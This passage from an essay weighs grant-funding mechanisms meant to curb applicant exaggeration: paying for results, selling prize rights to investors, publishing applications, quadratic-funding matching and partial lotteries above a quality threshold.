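A funder can also wait until the work is finished and pay for what it achieved. An applicant then has little to gain by exaggerating the chance of success, since failure earns nothing. The benchmark has a 45% chance of being published on time, so the funder would have to promise $100,000 for on-time publication to make the six months of work worth $45,000 on average. If the payment also depended on outside use, which is 50% likely after publication, the funder would have to promise $200,000.

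Like payment in arrears, this excludes people without savings, and here the researcher also has a 55% chance of never being paid.

Investors can take over this risk. According to a wiki page about Open Philanthropy, an AI essay contest with a first prize of $50,000 let entrants sell their rights to the prize money in advance. An investor who gave an essay a 15% chance of winning that prize would pay up to $7,500 for the rights. Anyone could sell, but buyers had to be accredited investors, which in the United States means mainly wealthy people and professionals.

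In the same way, an investor who gave the benchmark a 45% chance would pay the researcher up to $45,000 now for the right to the later $100,000. If the first draft convinced the investor that the chance was 80%, they might pay $80,000 and lose $35,000 on average. The funder's expected cost would still be $45,000. The researcher would still have a reason to exaggerate, but the investor would be risking their own money and would have a strong reason to check.

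Investors will want a profit, which raises the price the funder pays, and they may prefer applicants they already know. They also have little reason to avoid harmful projects, since they lose no more money on those than on useless ones. The funder still has to judge what the finished work was worth, so applicants can exaggerate their results instead of their forecasts.

Lightcone Commons applies a version of this idea to early grantmakers. The platform encourages funders to increase a grantmaker's budget if evaluators later judge their grants highly valuable. Applicants get their money at the start, and the early grantmaker bears the consequences of believing an inflated claim. This seems fairer to poor applicants than making them wait, although a grantmaker could still earn a larger budget by backing whatever the later evaluators are known to like.

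### Publishing applications

Anyone can dispute a claim in a public application, including people who know about an applicant's other funding or have tried the same idea. In June 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a round in which most of each application would be public. Applicants had to report any other funding they received during the round, and winners had to publish brief quarterly updates. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which gave readers a reason to examine projects.

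One reader warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on familiar names, and suggested collecting private judgements first, then recording how discussion changed them. Brooks replied that the organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round.

Public support can also mean less than it appears to. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice Initiative* describes how two donors with $600 between them assessed public projects. They gave to many projects, mostly because they thought an extra signal of support was worth more than an extra $10, but also because of the matching rule. Under quadratic funding, the organisers add up the square roots of all donations to a project and square the result. One donation of $100 brings the project $100, but ten donations of $10 bring it $1,000 if the matching fund is large enough.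 An applicant can easily exploit this by asking ten friends to donate $10 each.

Publicity may also make applicants less candid about their failures, though some organisations disclose them anyway. Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) reproduces a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, which he founded and which works to reform American shipping law. Its section on mistakes reports that about $60,000 for two academic teams has produced no meaningful results so far. This admission is useful to donors, but the organisation chose which mistakes to include, and both the mistakes it describes support its current plan to do more work with its own staff.

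Serious misconduct is harder to handle in public. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (November 2026) worried that grantmaking was becoming as freewheeling as it had been in 2022. He wanted a way to report problems but didn't know how to keep it from having a chilling effect. In the comments, Austin Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would settle allegations for the whole community. A body that heard both sides would handle accusations of fraud better than a comment thread, but it would be far too slow for ordinary exaggeration.

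### Drawing lots above a threshold

Under a partial lottery, evaluators reject applications below a threshold and draw the winners at random from the rest. Suppose twenty applicants for $45,000 grants pass and the funder can afford ten. If the funder ranked them instead, an exaggeration that moved someone from eleventh place to tenth would be worth the whole grant. In the lottery, nobody above the threshold gains by exaggerating. Someone just below it can still gain, but only an even chance of a grant, worth $22,500 on average.

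A lottery ignores whatever evaluators know about the differences between the twenty applications. If the ten best are worth 1.5 times the funding bar on average and the others 1.1 times, a lottery gets 1.3 on average, about 13% less than a perfect ranking would. If evaluators can't tell the twenty apart, the lottery does no worse than their ranking would.

Good projects miss out on grants for reasons other than lack of money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications and that many of the rest had "great ideas". Some missed out because there wasn't enough money, and a lottery could have chosen among those. Others missed out because the evaluators had conflicts of interest or couldn't investigate deeply enough to feel comfortable, and a lottery would not have made those projects safer to fund.

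New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied by 2019. Of the 126 who answered, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants, but only 40% supported it for other kinds. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. The survey didn't measure exaggeration, but applicants still had to pass a threshold, and most evidently saw little reason to make less effort.

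Applicants in a funding lottery could improve their odds by entering several versions of the same project. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* already tells people who submit more than one application to make sure funders could sensibly pay for all of them at once. A lottery would need a stricter rule, such as one entry per team, and someone would have to check for teams that had split in name only to get extra entries.

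Drawing lots would also help funders find out what their money changes. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so a funder that followed both groups for two years could see how many losers did the work anyway. Future applicants could then base their counterfactual share on that figure instead of on a guess about themselves.
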